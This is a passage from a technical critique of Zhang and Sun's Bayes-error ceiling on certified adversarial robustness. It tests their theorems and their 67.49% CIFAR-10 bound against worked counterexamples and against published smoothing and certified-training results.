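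If inputs with different most probable classes are always more than 2ε apart, a classifier can predict each input's most probable class everywhere within ε of it, and the ceiling is one minus the Bayes error, the same as for ordinary accuracy. If some of these inputs are closer than that, and there are no ties for the most probable class, the ceiling is lower. When the labels are certain, this rule reduces to Pydi and Jog's condition that a robust error of zero is possible only if the classes are at least 2ε apart.

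### What the ceiling takes as given

A ceiling holds for one norm and one radius, because two pictures can be close in one norm and far apart in another. If a cat picture and a dog picture differ slightly in every colour value, an L∞ adversary may be able to make them identical, while an L2 adversary may be able to do so only if they differ in just a few values.

Image format also matters under L2. Replacing each pixel with four identical copies adds no information, but it doubles the L2 distance between two images. An adversary with the same radius is then as strong as one with half that radius on the original images. The copying doesn't change L∞ distances, so an L∞ adversary stays equally strong.

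The ceiling also assumes that the original label remains the right answer everywhere within ε. In the touching-classes example, an adversary may move an input from 0.45 to 0.55, where unperturbed inputs have the label "upper", and the definition still requires "lower". Pydi and Jog discuss an alternative definition that compares the classifier's answer with the true label at the perturbed point. Under that definition, the classifier that switches at 0.5 has no robust errors at any radius, and the 80% ceiling disappears. (Zhang and Sun derive some of their bounds from a stricter definition, to which the ceiling here doesn't apply.)

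For images, the usual justification is that changes of this size are too small to alter what a picture shows. If this were strictly true, the ceiling would be 100%, because a careful observer could give every perturbed picture its original label, and the observer's rule would be a perfectly robust classifier. A ceiling below 100% therefore means that no such rule exists, because either some unperturbed pictures have uncertain labels or some perturbed pictures could have come from two classes.

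The ceiling holds for every classifier, so it can't be raised by using a larger network, an ensemble or a system that cleans up images before classifying them. The best network with a given architecture may fall short of the ceiling.

More training data can bring a classifier closer to the ceiling but not past it. Bhagoji and colleagues calculated the lowest average robust error that any learning rule can achieve from n examples of two Gaussian classes with unknown means. In their formula, this error falls as n grows and levels off at the average robust Bayes error. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for two classes with smoothly varying posteriors and L2 perturbations. In the worst case, the robust error exceeds the Bayes error, up to constant factors, by the sum of a term that vanishes with more data and a term that depends on the perturbation radius. The radius term remains even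 if the learner knows the distribution exactly. In one of their examples, this term is proportional to the radius raised to the power ¾, so halving the radius reduces it by about 40%.

Adding information to the input, however, changes the distribution. For example, a sharper picture, or a second one from the front, might show whether the animal in Zhang and Sun's ambiguous photograph is a cat or a dog.

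To raise the ceiling, the new information must also survive the adversary's changes. Suppose we extend the label-noise example with a sensor that reads 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, and an L∞ adversary can change the reading by up to ε. The Bayes error drops to zero, and the ceiling rises from 90% to 100% for every ε below 0.5. If the sensor instead reads 0 for cats and 0.1 for dogs, the Bayes error still drops to zero, so clean accuracy can rise by ten points. But at ε = 0.1 the adversary can give cats and dogs the same reading, so the ceiling on robust accuracy stays at 90%.

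Selecting the data changes the distribution too. If a benchmark's curators dropped every input between 0.35 and 0.65 from the touching-classes example, the ceiling at ε = 0.1 would rise from 80% to 100%, but it would still be 80% for a classifier used on the full range of inputs.

### Why a test set can have a higher ceiling than its population

All these ceilings describe a population, meaning the distribution that produces the inputs. A test set is a finite sample from that distribution and has its own ceiling, which we can compute by matching examples. If no two test examples with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, that ceiling is 100%. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest test example achieves it, because any point within ε of one example is more than ε away from every example with another label. But this classifier needs the test labels in advance, and its perfect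 score is little evidence of how it would perform on new inputs.

In many dimensions, the population ceiling and the test-set ceiling can differ substantially. Suppose the touching-classes example has 3,072 independent coordinates, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds 0.5. For an L∞ adversary with ε = 0.1, the population ceiling is still 80%, because the adversary only needs to change the first coordinate. But two random inputs lie within 2ε of each other only if they differ by at most 0.2 in every coordinate. The probability of this is 0.36 for each coordinate and about 10⁻¹³⁶³ for all 3,072. A test set of 10,000 examples will practically never contain such a close pair, so its ceiling will be 100%.

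The problem also arises in much lower dimensions. With 20 coordinates, fewer than 1 in 100 test sets of 10,000 examples would contain even one close pair with different labels. Dohmatob cites results by Harel and Mannor implying that, for distance-based attacks, the number of examples needed to estimate the optimal coupling cost grows exponentially with the dimension.

The error has a predictable direction. The best classifier for the population is also available for the test set, and some other classifier may fit that particular sample better. On average, the test set's ceiling is therefore at least as high as the population's. Close pairs with different labels in a test set are evidence of a population ceiling below 100%, subject to sampling error. Their absence is weak evidence of a high one. If the label in the example with 3,072 coordinates switched every 0.1 along the first coordinate,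 the population ceiling would be 50%, and the test set would still show no close pairs. (Researchers have measured the distances between classes in image benchmarks.)

To say more about the population, we have to assume something about inputs outside the sample. If we assume the classes are more than 2ε apart everywhere, the ceiling is 100%. If we assume each class is Gaussian and the covariances are equal, we can calculate the ceiling from estimates of the means and the covariance.

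A weaker assumption limits how far each class spreads from its centre. Suppose the centres of two equally likely classes are Δ apart and at most a fraction a of each class lies more than t from its own centre. Applying Dohmatob's argument to pairs of points within 2ε of each other then gives a robust Bayes error of at least ½ − a at radius ε = t + Δ/2. This bound is useful only for strong adversaries, because it is positive only if more than half of each class lies within ε of its centre. At an L∞ radius of 8/255, more than half of all cat pictures would have to differ from one another by at most 16/255 in every colour value, which is plainly false for photographs.

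The smoothness assumptions of Zhang and colleagues allow small radii, but their results give only the order of magnitude of the worst case, not a ceiling for a particular dataset. Calculating a numerical ceiling for a population of images requires a more specific model of how the classes are distributed in the space between the observed examples, and the ceiling is only as reliable as that model.

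The table gives the population ceiling for each combination of Bayes error and distance, with the one-dimensional examples at ε = 0.1.

| Bayes error β | Inputs with different most probable classes | Ceiling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | More than 2ε apart | 100% | Touching classes after removing inputs from 0.35 to 0.65: 100% |
| Zero | Closer than 2ε | Below 100% | Touching classes: 80% |
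| Positive | None, or more than 2ε apart | 1 − β | Label noise with "cat" most probable everywhere: 90% |
| Positive | Closer than 2ε | Below 1 − β | Label noise with a switch at 0.5: 72% |

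## Which of Zhang and Sun's bounds hold?

Zhang and Sun give three theorems, two corollaries and a numerical formula for the ceiling. We can test all of them on distributions simple enough that we know the true ceiling. A proposed ceiling is wrong if even one classifier has a higher robust accuracy. If it is above the true ceiling, it still holds but is loose. Readers can redo the short calculations below with a table of the normal distribution. None of these tests comes from published criticism of the paper. Equation numbers are from the preprint.

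### Robust training and the blurred distribution

In Theorem 1, Zhang and Sun claim that optimising a classifier for certified robustness means fitting it to the blurred distribution instead of the original one. Their motivation is that a classifier that is robust at a cat picture labels every picture within ε of it "cat", so the picture's label in effect spreads to all its neighbours. The blurred distribution is the result of spreading every example's label this way, with common examples counting for more than rare ones, so that each point receives a weighted mix of the labels around it.

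The proof starts from the share s of an example's perturbation set on which the classifier gives the example's label. Robustness requires s = 1, so Zhang and Sun write robust accuracy as the average of ⌊s⌋, which is s rounded down to a whole number: 1 if s = 1 and 0 otherwise. The average of s itself is the classifier's accuracy on the blurred distribution. The proof then switches to the blurred distribution as if the floor made no difference.

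But ⌊s⌋ is smaller than s whenever s lies strictly between 0 and 1. The argument therefore gives only an inequality:

robust accuracy = E⌊s⌋ ≤ E[s] = accuracy on blurred data ≤ 1 − β′,

where β′ is the Bayes error of the blurred distribution. This is the random-noise bound derived earlier, so 1 − β′ is a valid ceiling.

The stronger claim, that robust training fits the blurred distribution, is false. Blurring averages the labels around a point, but robustness requires the classifier to be right on the whole perturbation set. The classifier with the highest E[s] can therefore have a low E⌊s⌋.

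For example, let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with two classes, 0 and 1. The posterior of class 0 is 0.6 below x = 0.5 and 0.4 above it, and ε is 0.25. Compare a classifier that switches its answer at 0.5 with one that always answers "0":

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on blurred data | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "0" below 0.5 and "1" above | 60% | 57.5% | 30% |
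| Always answers "0" | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The switching classifier is the Bayes classifier, and it is also optimal on the blurred data. Random noise moves one input in eight across 0.5, so the classifier's accuracy on the blurred data is 0.875 × 0.6 + 0.125 × 0.4 = 57.5%. But an adversary can move every input between 0.25 and 0.75 across 0.5, so the classifier can be robustly correct only on the other half of the inputs. It is correct on 60% of those, so its robust accuracy is 30%. A constant classifier has no decision boundary, so an adversary can't lower its 50% accuracy.

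The true ceiling is also 50%, because we can pair every class-0 input with a class-1 input at most 2ε = 0.5 away. Class 0 has 60% of its inputs in the lower half of the interval, and class 1 has 40%. We first pair as many inputs as possible at the same position, which covers 80% of each class. We then pair the remaining class-0 inputs, all in the lower half, with class-1 inputs exactly 0.5 above them. So training for accuracy on the blurred data would produce a classifier whose robust accuracy is 20 points below the best possible.

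### Why blurring never lowers the Bayes error

Theorem 2 is that the Bayes error of the blurred distribution is at least that of the original, β ≤ β′. It holds because, as before, any classifier for blurred data does equally well on the original data if we add the noise first. Zhang and Sun prove it by comparing densities instead. Let p_k(x) be the joint density of input x and class k. A classifier for blurred data must choose one class for the average of p_k(x − u) over all random displacements u, and it can't do better than someone who could choose separately for each u:

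max_k (average of p_k(x − u)) ≤ average of (max_k p_k(x − u)).

The integral of the left side over x is the best accuracy on blurred data, and the integral of the right side is the best accuracy on the original data.

Zhang and Sun's own version leaves out the class weights and integrates one minus the largest density over all inputs. That integral is infinite when the input space is unbounded. Both errors are easy to fix by weighting the classes and integrating only the largest density, as above.

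Blurring raises the Bayes error from 40% to 42.5% in the example with posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4, but it doesn't always raise it. If the same class is the most probable one at every input, as in the label-noise example where every input has a 90/10 split, the Bayes error doesn't change. Zhang and Sun write that the blurred distribution "invariably" has larger uncertainty, and in their abstract that accuracy "inevitably decreases in the pursuit of robustness". Theorem 2 doesn't justify either word, because it allows equality, and in the label-noise example the best ordinary classifier loses no accuracy by being robust.

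### Counting every uncertain input as a failure

In Theorem 3 and its two corollaries, Zhang and Sun add a condition to the usual definition of robustness. The usual definition requires the classifier to answer y everywhere within ε of a labelled input (x, y). The added condition requires that, for every input x′ within ε of x and every label y′ that can occur with x′, the classifier answers y′ at x′.

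A classifier gives one answer per input, so it can't meet this condition at an input with two possible labels, however improbable one of them is. The robust error is therefore at least the share of inputs with uncertain labels, which is Theorem 3. This proof is correct under the stricter definition.

Corollary 1 is for cases where we know the Bayes error but not the posteriors. With K classes, the most probable class has a posterior of at least 1/K. An uncertain input therefore adds at most 1 − 1/K times its probability to the Bayes error, and the share of uncertain inputs is at least

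β × K/(K − 1).

The corollary implies that robust error is at least twice the Bayes error with two classes, but only a ninth more than the Bayes error with ten. A ten-class problem with a Bayes error of 5% would therefore have robust accuracy capped at 94.4%. If a ten-class benchmark with a low Bayes error has a much lower cap, something other than the corollary must account for it.

Under the usual definition, both results fail in the label-noise example. Every input in the example has an uncertain label, so Theorem 3 gives an upper bound of 0%. Corollary 1 subtracts twice the Bayes error of 10% from 100%, which gives an upper bound of 80%. But a classifier that always answers "cat" has a robust accuracy of 90% at every radius.

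The disagreement comes from how the two definitions score an ambiguous input. Suppose the same picture appears ten times, labeled "cat" nine times and "dog" once. Under the usual definition, a classifier that answers "cat" for the picture and everything around it is robustly right nine times and wrong once. Under the stricter definition, it fails all ten times because "dog" was also a possible label.

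Theorem 3 is even further off for the two normal distributions with means +2 and −2. Both densities are positive everywhere, so any number could have come from either class, and Theorem 3 gives a ceiling of 0% at every radius. But the classifier that switches classes at zero has a robust accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.5.

Corollary 2 also counts inputs that have certain labels themselves but lie within ε of an uncertain input. These form a margin around the uncertain region. Among all regions with a given volume, a ball has the smallest surface, which gives a minimum size for the margin. In n dimensions, the corollary's lower bound on the robust error is

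2 ε_eff p_min V^((n−1)/n) + share of inputs with uncertain labels,

where V is the volume of the uncertain region, p_min is the lowest density of the inputs, and ε_eff is the radius of the Euclidean ball with the same volume as the perturbation set.

For example, suppose x is uniform from 0 to 1 and every input is a cat, except between 0.4 and 0.6, where the posterior is 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". This uncertain region contains 20% of the inputs, and at ε = 0.1 the margins on either side contain another 20% in total. Corollary 2 therefore gives a robust error of at least 40%, which is exact under the stricter definition. Under the usual definition, a classifier that always answers "cat" has a robust error of 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% at every radius, so the maximum robust accuracy is 92%, not the 60% that Corollary 2 implies.

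Corollary 2 also requires inputs around the uncertain region to make up the margin, a condition Zhang and Sun don't state. In the label-noise example with x uniform from 0 to 1, the uncertain region is the whole interval, so there is no margin. At ε = 0.1, the expression still adds 20% for a margin, which gives a robust error of 120%.

Zhang and Sun also give an exact value for the robust error under the stricter definition. Their Equation 26 sets it equal to the share of blurred inputs with uncertain labels, which can be too low. Suppose two equally common classes each form a tight cluster, and the clusters are 1.5ε apart. Some points between them lie within ε of both. A classifier can give only one answer at such a point, so it must fail on one of the clusters, and the robust error is 50%. But blurring each cluster evenly over ±ε puts only a quarter of each class in the region where they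 overlap, so Equation 26 gives 25%.

Zhang and Sun acknowledge that existing studies use only the usual definition of certified robust accuracy, partly because the true labels of neighbouring inputs are often unknown, and that the results can exceed the bounds from Theorem 3. The two definitions can give very different numbers for the same network. On Moons, a synthetic dataset with two crescent-shaped classes, Zhang and Sun report that one of their networks has a certified robust accuracy of 84.24% under the usual definition and less than one in ten million under the stricter one.

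### The formula behind the published ceilings

For the usual definition, Zhang and Sun provide Equation 27, from which they calculate the ceilings they compare with trained networks, including the 67.49% for CIFAR-10. The calculation has four steps:

1. Blur the data. Let q(x) be the density of the blurred inputs and q(k|x) the posterior of class k for a blurred input.
2. Give every blurred input its most probable label.
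3. Find the set K of points that have blurred inputs with different most probable labels within ε of them. This is a band around the decision boundary.
4. Count all the blurred data in K as errors. Outside K, count only the data that don't belong to the most probable class.

The robust error is then supposed to be

∫_K q(x) dx + ∫_outside K (1 − max_k q(k|x)) q(x) dx.

Zhang and Sun explain the first term by saying that no input close to the boundary can be robust. This is true of a classifier whose boundary is there, but a classifier may have its boundary elsewhere or have none.

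Step 2 describes a single classifier, the Bayes classifier for the blurred data. In steps 3 and 4, an adversary with radius ε attacks it, starting from inputs that step 1 has already moved by up to ε. Equation 27 therefore measures that classifier's robust error on data that were already perturbed before the attack. A lower bound for all classifiers would have to consider the others too and count the perturbation only once.

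#### Two bell curves: the perturbation counts twice

In the earlier bell-curve example with ε = 0.5, the boundary for the blurred data is at zero by symmetry, and K runs from −0.5 to 0.5. A blurred input from the upper class is 2 + z + u, where z is a standard normal variable and u is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5.

The chance that such an input falls below 0.5 is the average of Φ(t) for t between −2 and −1, which is 7.48%. (The average of Φ between a and b is [G(b) − G(a)]/(b − a), with G(t) = tΦ(t) + φ(t), where φ is the bell curve itself.) The chance that it falls below −0.5 is the average of Φ(t) for t between −3 and −2, or 0.81%. The difference, 6.67%, is the share inside K. The lower class gives the same numbers by symmetry, so Equation 27 yields

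6.67% + 0.81% = 7.48%.

The classifier that switches at zero has a robust error of Φ(−1.5) = 6.68%. So the supposed minimum is higher than what an actual classifier achieves. (The 6.67% in the first term is close to the true robust error only by coincidence.)

In this test, the classifier in step 2 is the right one because switching at zero also minimizes the robust error. All of the excess comes from blurring the data before the attack.

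The excess is larger for compact, well-separated classes. Suppose two equally common classes form tight clusters 2.5ε apart. A classifier with its boundary halfway between them is robustly right about every input, because each cluster is 1.25ε from the boundary, so the true ceiling is 100%. Blurring spreads each cluster over a width of 2ε and shrinks the gap between the classes to 0.5ε. A quarter of each blurred class now lies within ε of the other, so Equation 27 gives a robust error of 25% and a ceiling of 75%. Equation 27 gives a ceiling of 100% only when the clusters are at least 3ε apart, although a gap slightly larger than 2ε is enough for perfect robustness.

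#### A 0.6/0.4 split: the wrong classifier

In the example where the posterior of class 0 switches from 0.6 to 0.4 at x = 0.5, with ε = 0.25, the set K runs from 0.25 to 0.75. It contains half of the blurred data. Outside K, the most probable class still has a posterior of 0.6, so 40% of the other half are errors. Equation 27 gives

50% + 20% = 70%,

or a ceiling of 30%. The constant classifier has a robust accuracy of 50%, so the formula is wrong by 20 points.

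The formula fails here because it assumes that the best robust classifier still switches at 0.5. The posterior is only 0.6 on one side and 0.4 on the other, so switching gains ten points of clean accuracy but exposes half of all inputs to attack. The best robust classifier forgoes that gain by not switching. Blurring twice doesn't explain the failure, because the switching classifier also has a robust error of 70% on the original data.

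A classifier that always predicts the most common class is robustly correct on every example of that class at any radius, so no valid ceiling can be lower than that class's share of the data. For the two bell curves that share is 50%, but the ceiling from Equation 27 is 33.5% at ε = 3 and approaches 0% as ε grows.

#### A bound in the opposite direction

Equation 27 gives a usable bound, but in the opposite direction from the one Zhang and Sun intended. Let h be the classifier from step 2, and fix one displacement u. Moving every input by u and then applying h is the same as applying a shifted copy of h, which returns h(x + u) at x, to the original inputs. The robust accuracy of h on the blurred data is therefore the average, over all displacements u, of the shifted copies' robust accuracies on the original data. None of these can exceed the ceiling, so the robust accuracy of h on the blurred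 data can't either.

So one minus Equation 27 is at most the true ceiling. This argument assumes that exact ties between classes have probability zero and that the density is positive everywhere, because Equation 27 leaves out any place with no blurred data, where a real classifier still has to give an answer. In the bell-curve test, the shifted copies are classifiers that switch classes between −0.5 and 0.5. Their average robust accuracy is 92.52%, and the best of them, which switches at zero, reaches 93.32%.

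So even with an exact density that met these conditions, the CIFAR-10 calculation would have shown that some classifier can reach a robust accuracy of at least 67.49%, not that 67.49% is the maximum.

### Later papers and corrections

Zhang and Sun rely on Equation 27 again in a 2024 follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, about a weaker guarantee that allows a classifier to fail on a small share of each perturbation set. The paper defines ordinary robustness in the usual way and presents the same formula as the exact minimum of the robust error over all classifiers. The bell curves are a counterexample. The paper's upper bound for the weaker guarantee uses the same formula with a smaller radius, so it depends on the same mistake.

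There appears to be no published critique, erratum or reply. Zhang and Sun revised their preprint once, in June 2024, a month after posting it, and the abstract still gives the bound of 67.49%. On the project page, they describe optimising for certified robustness as "equivalent" to fitting the blurred distribution, and call the result a "hard ceiling". In *Optimisation Problems in Constrained Machine Learning*, a summary of doctoral work, Zhang (2026) writes slightly more cautiously that the analysis "estimates" an upper bound of 67.49%, but still claims that accuracy inevitably decreases.

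### The bound that survives

The inequality from Theorem 1 and the comparison in Theorem 2 together give a sound result:

robust accuracy ≤ 1 − β′ ≤ 1 − β.

The table compares this ceiling with the others on five distributions, under the usual definition of robustness. An entry below the true ceiling is not a valid upper bound.

| Distribution | True ceiling | 1 − β′ | Theorem 3 | Corollary 1 | Equation 27 |
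|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise, 90/10 everywhere, ε = 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 0% | 80% | 90% |
| Touching classes with certain labels, ε = 0.1 | 80% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Two bell curves, ε = 0.5 | 93.32% | 97.27% | 0% | 95.45% | 92.52% |
| Posterior of 0.6, then 0.4, ε = 0.25 | 50% | 57.5% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Two tight clusters 2.5ε apart | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Theorem 3 and Corollary 1 set no limit for the touching classes, because they account only for labels that are uncertain before any perturbation. Equation 27 is exact in the first two rows, so testing it only on cases like these would give no reason to doubt it. The label-noise example has no boundary to attack. In the touching-classes example, the best robust classifier switches classes where the formula assumes, and the inputs are spread so evenly that blurring doesn't change the amount of data near the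 boundary.

The ceiling that still holds can be well above the true one, especially in many dimensions, but it can still be informative for simple two-dimensional data. On Moons, with an L∞ radius of 0.15, Zhang and Sun calculated a blurred Bayes error of 9.24%, which gives a valid ceiling of 90.76%. Their published ceiling for the same data, from Equation 27, is 85.72%. If their calculations are accurate and the density meets the conditions above, the true ceiling for Moons is between these two values.

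## Is 67.49% a real ceiling for CIFAR-10?

67.49% is almost certainly not a real ceiling for CIFAR-10 at L∞ radius 2/255, because randomised smoothing has almost certainly produced classifiers with higher robust accuracy. The first such result dates from 2019, five years before Zhang and Sun published the ceiling. Deterministic certificates haven't passed 67.49% yet, but they have come within 1.5 points.

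### How Zhang and Sun obtained the figure

Zhang and Sun calculated ceilings for Moons, Chan, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Moons and Chan are synthetic datasets with two classes and two numbers per input. FashionMNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, each with 784 values. Both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 have ten equally common classes. Calculating a ceiling with Equation 27 requires the density of each class, which has an exact formula for Moons. For the other three datasets, Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a small cloud of probability around every known example and adds up the clouds.

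They then trained two networks per dataset to compare with the ceilings, one in the ordinary way and one with small-box certified training. They used three-layer networks for the synthetic data and seven-layer convolutional networks for the images. The small-box method first runs an attack to find a damaging point in the perturbation set, then applies interval bounds only to a small box around that point, which constrains the network less than bounding the whole set.

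| Dataset | L∞ radius | Bayes error | Bayes error after blurring | Published ceiling | Certified accuracy of their network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 8.54% | 9.24% | 85.72% | 84.24% |
| Chan | 0.15 | 5.39% | 9.66% | under 40% (implied) | 32.35% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 3.1% to 5.2% | not given | about 75% | 73.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 3.1% to 5.2% | not given | 67.49% | 60.12% |

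(The range of 3.1% to 5.2% covers both picture datasets. For CIFAR-10, the body of the paper gives a robust error of 32.7%, which would make the ceiling 67.3%, slightly below the 67.49% in the abstract.)

On Moons, the ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 91.23%, close to the best possible 91.46%, and a certified accuracy of about 80%. Certified training lowers the clean accuracy to 89.66% and raises the certified accuracy to 84.24%, 1.5 points below the published ceiling. A score below the ceiling doesn't show that the ceiling is a real limit, although Zhang and Sun take such small gaps as evidence that their bound is informative.

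The Chan result shows that this comparison can prove little. Zhang and Sun report that their ceilings exceed the certified accuracies by 1.5 to 7.1 points across the datasets. The certified accuracy for Chan is 32.35%, so its ceiling would be below 40%. Yet Chan's two classes are equally common, so a classifier that gives the same answer for every input has a robust accuracy of 50% at any radius. If the reported numbers are right, both the trained network's certified accuracy and the supposed ceiling are lower than the accuracy of this trivial classifier.

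Zhang and Sun also compare the CIFAR-10 ceiling with published results. They describe certified accuracy as rising only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. Both figures come from deterministic certificates, and the comparison omits randomised smoothing, which had already reached a higher figure.

### Smoothed classifiers above 67.49%

In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 test images at L∞ radius 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 86.2%. They used ordinary smoothing certificates but trained the base network differently. For each training image, they looked for a small change that misleads the smoothed classifier by averaging the base network's class probabilities over a few noisy copies, shifting the image in the direction that lowered the average for the true class, and repeating.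 They then trained the base network on noisy copies of the shifted image.

Smoothing gives L2 guarantees, so Salman and colleagues had to convert them to L∞ guarantees. An L∞ adversary with radius 2/255 can at most change all 3,072 values by 2/255, which moves a picture an L2 distance of just under 0.435. A classifier robust at that L2 radius is therefore also robust at L∞ radius 2/255. The conversion is conservative, because the L2 guarantee also covers many changes that the L∞ adversary can't make, such as a large change to a single value.

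Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, but this can't explain the 68.2% result. Salman and colleagues certified the full test set of 10,000 images. If their classifier were robust on only 6,749 of them, false certificates could occur only on the other 3,251. We would then expect about three false certificates at most, but reaching 68.2% would take 71.

Sampling error is a more serious concern. With 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.47 points, so 68.2% is 1.5 standard errors above 67.49%. If a classifier's population accuracy were exactly 67.49%, it would score 68.2% or more on about one test set in fifteen. The 68.2% is also the highest score among all the models in Salman and colleagues' paper, which makes a lucky score more likely. Their result is good evidence against the ceiling, but not conclusive.

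Later results strengthen the case against the ceiling. Most papers report certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.5, which is stricter than 0.435, so a score above 67.49% at 0.5 is evidence against the ceiling. A model that scores slightly below 67.49% at 0.5 may still exceed it at 0.435.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, add the noise that smoothing requires, remove most of it with a diffusion model (a network trained to recover pictures from noisy versions), and run an ordinary classifier on the result. On the full test set, their best classifier's certified accuracy is 79.3% at L2 radius 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. A straight line between these points gives about 69.1% at 0.435. The true value is probably a little higher, because accuracy falls faster as the radius grows (by 11.9 points from zero to 0.25 and 13.8 from 0.25 to 0.5).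 On 10,000 images, 69.1% would be more than three standard errors above 67.49%.

*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model as the classifier. For each class, the model tries to reconstruct the image assuming it belongs to that class, then predicts the class with the best reconstruction. The smoothed version of this classifier has a clean accuracy of 91.2% and certified accuracies of 82.2% at L2 radius 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5, so it exceeds 67.49% even at the stricter radius.

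But Chen and colleagues tested only 512 images, so the standard error is about two points, and 70.7% is again only about 1.5 standard errors above the supposed ceiling. A straight-line estimate at 0.435 is about 73.7%, which would be three standard errors above it. They also used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of the usual 100,000, which weakens the lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and so probably lowered their certified accuracy.

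Some later methods fall short of 67.49%. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the base classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes and certified 62.8% of 500 images at L2 radius 0.5. Their gains over earlier methods come at larger radii.

They also tested Carlini and colleagues' method with a much smaller base classifier, a ResNet-110. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 57.0%, compared with 65.5% for the large pretrained network that Carlini and colleagues used. The data distribution is the same, so the lower score reflects the classifier and its training rather than class overlap.

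| Method | Test images | Clean accuracy | Certified at L2 0.25 | Certified at L2 0.435 | Certified at L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, best model at each radius | 10,000 | 86.2% (model for 0.435) | 81% | 68.2% | 63% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 91.2% | 79.3% | about 69% (interpolated) | 65.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 512 | 91.2% | 82.2% | about 74% (interpolated) | 70.7% |
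| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 500 | 75.2% | 69.6% | about 65% (interpolated) | 62.8% |

### Does extra training data change the ceiling?

Some of these classifiers learned from more than the CIFAR-10 training set. Carlini and colleagues used a classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger set of photographs. Salman and colleagues don't say which of their models scored 68.2%, but it almost certainly used extra data too. Without extra data, their best models certified 73% at L2 radius 0.25 and 58% at 0.5, which suggests about 62% at 0.435. Pretraining on ImageNet and adding unlabelled pictures raised these figures to 81% and 63%, which suggests about 68% at 0.435.

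Zhang and Sun could reply that such classifiers don't count. In Appendix C, they write that a classifier should learn only from the training data provided, and that any additional data must be considered part of the original distribution. On this view, pretraining a classifier on ImageNet changes the distribution and therefore the ceiling.

This reply conflicts with their own definition of the ceiling. They define the lowest robust error as the minimum over all classifiers, meaning all measurable functions from pictures to labels, and they stress that the bound doesn't depend on any specific classifier. It therefore doesn't matter how someone found the function. If a programmer had guessed the weights of Carlini and colleagues' network without looking at any pictures, the network would have the same robust accuracy. Extra training data can help researchers find a better function, but the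 test pictures still come from the CIFAR-10 distribution.

The reply also wouldn't cover Chen and colleagues, whose diffusion model used no data beyond CIFAR-10.

It would make sense to ask instead for the best robust accuracy that any training method can reach from 50,000 labelled pictures. That limit may well be lower than the ceiling, but it would depend on how fast methods can learn, and Equation 27 has no term for the number of training examples.

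### Deterministic certificates up to 2026

Deterministic methods are still below 67.49%. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) retrained the main certified-training methods with the same seven-layer architecture, better-chosen settings and the same verifier. At L∞ radius 2/255, the small-box method's certified accuracy rose from 62.84%, the figure that Zhang and Sun cite for 2023, to 63.61%. Plain interval training rose from 52.85% to 55.99%. The best method, which mixes an attack-based loss with an interval-based one, reached 64.41%. Much of the apparent limit in older results was therefore due to tuning. Zhang and Sun's small-box network reached 60.12%, 3.5 points below the same method's result in *CTBENCH*.

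Two methods from 2026 train the network to imitate a teacher that is robust against attacks but hard to certify. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports 64.60% certified accuracy with 81.55% clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues reached 65.08%.

The highest deterministic certified accuracy is 66.04%, which Ladner and colleagues reported for the smaller CIFAR-10 network in the 2026 verification competition. If just over a fifth of the images on which verification timed out are robust, that network's robust accuracy on the test set exceeds 67.49%.

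The 67.49% ceiling would have to hold for smoothed classifiers too, because Equation 27 describes only the data, not the method of proof. Zhang and Sun define certified accuracy in terms of deterministic verification, but that doesn't restrict the ceiling to deterministic methods.

### Is the Bayes error estimate plausible?

Zhang and Sun put the Bayes errors of FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 between 3.1% and 5.2%, using a separate method based on label uncertainty rather than their density estimates. Even the lower end is too high for CIFAR-10. One of the classifiers that Carlini and colleagues used has a test accuracy of 97.9% on unperturbed images. Its error is 2.1%, with a standard error of about 0.14 points, so the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 is very unlikely to exceed 2.4%.

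The same classifier provides a check on the density estimate. At ε = 0, Equation 27 reduces to the Bayes error of the estimated density, apart from exact ties. For CIFAR-10, this error should be no more than about 2.4%. A much larger value would show that the estimate contains overlap that the real distribution doesn't have. Zhang and Sun don't report the value at ε = 0. They note that the robust errors from Equation 27 are at least six times the Bayes errors and attribute the difference mainly to uncertainty that certified training creates. But the two sets of errors come from different methods, so an error in the density estimate could explain some or all of the difference.

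### How density estimation can create overlap

Kernel density estimation blurs the data by spreading each training picture into a cloud, called the kernel. Drawing a picture from the estimated density is the same as picking a training picture at random and adding noise as wide as the kernel. Zhang and Sun then blur this density again to represent the perturbation, so some of the final overlap may come from the kernel.

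The amount of overlap depends on the kernel's width, or bandwidth. Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture are at L2 distance D, and each gets a Gaussian kernel with standard deviation h in every direction. The best classifier for the two resulting distributions has an error of Φ(−D/(2h)). This is less than one in a million if h is a tenth of D, and 31% if h equals D. With ten equally common classes and no picture that appears under two labels, the estimated Bayes error rises from 0% to 90% as h grows, and each value in between occurs at some bandwidth. Zhang and Sun state neither the kernel nor the bandwidth they used for CIFAR-10, so nobody can check how much of the overlap comes from this choice.

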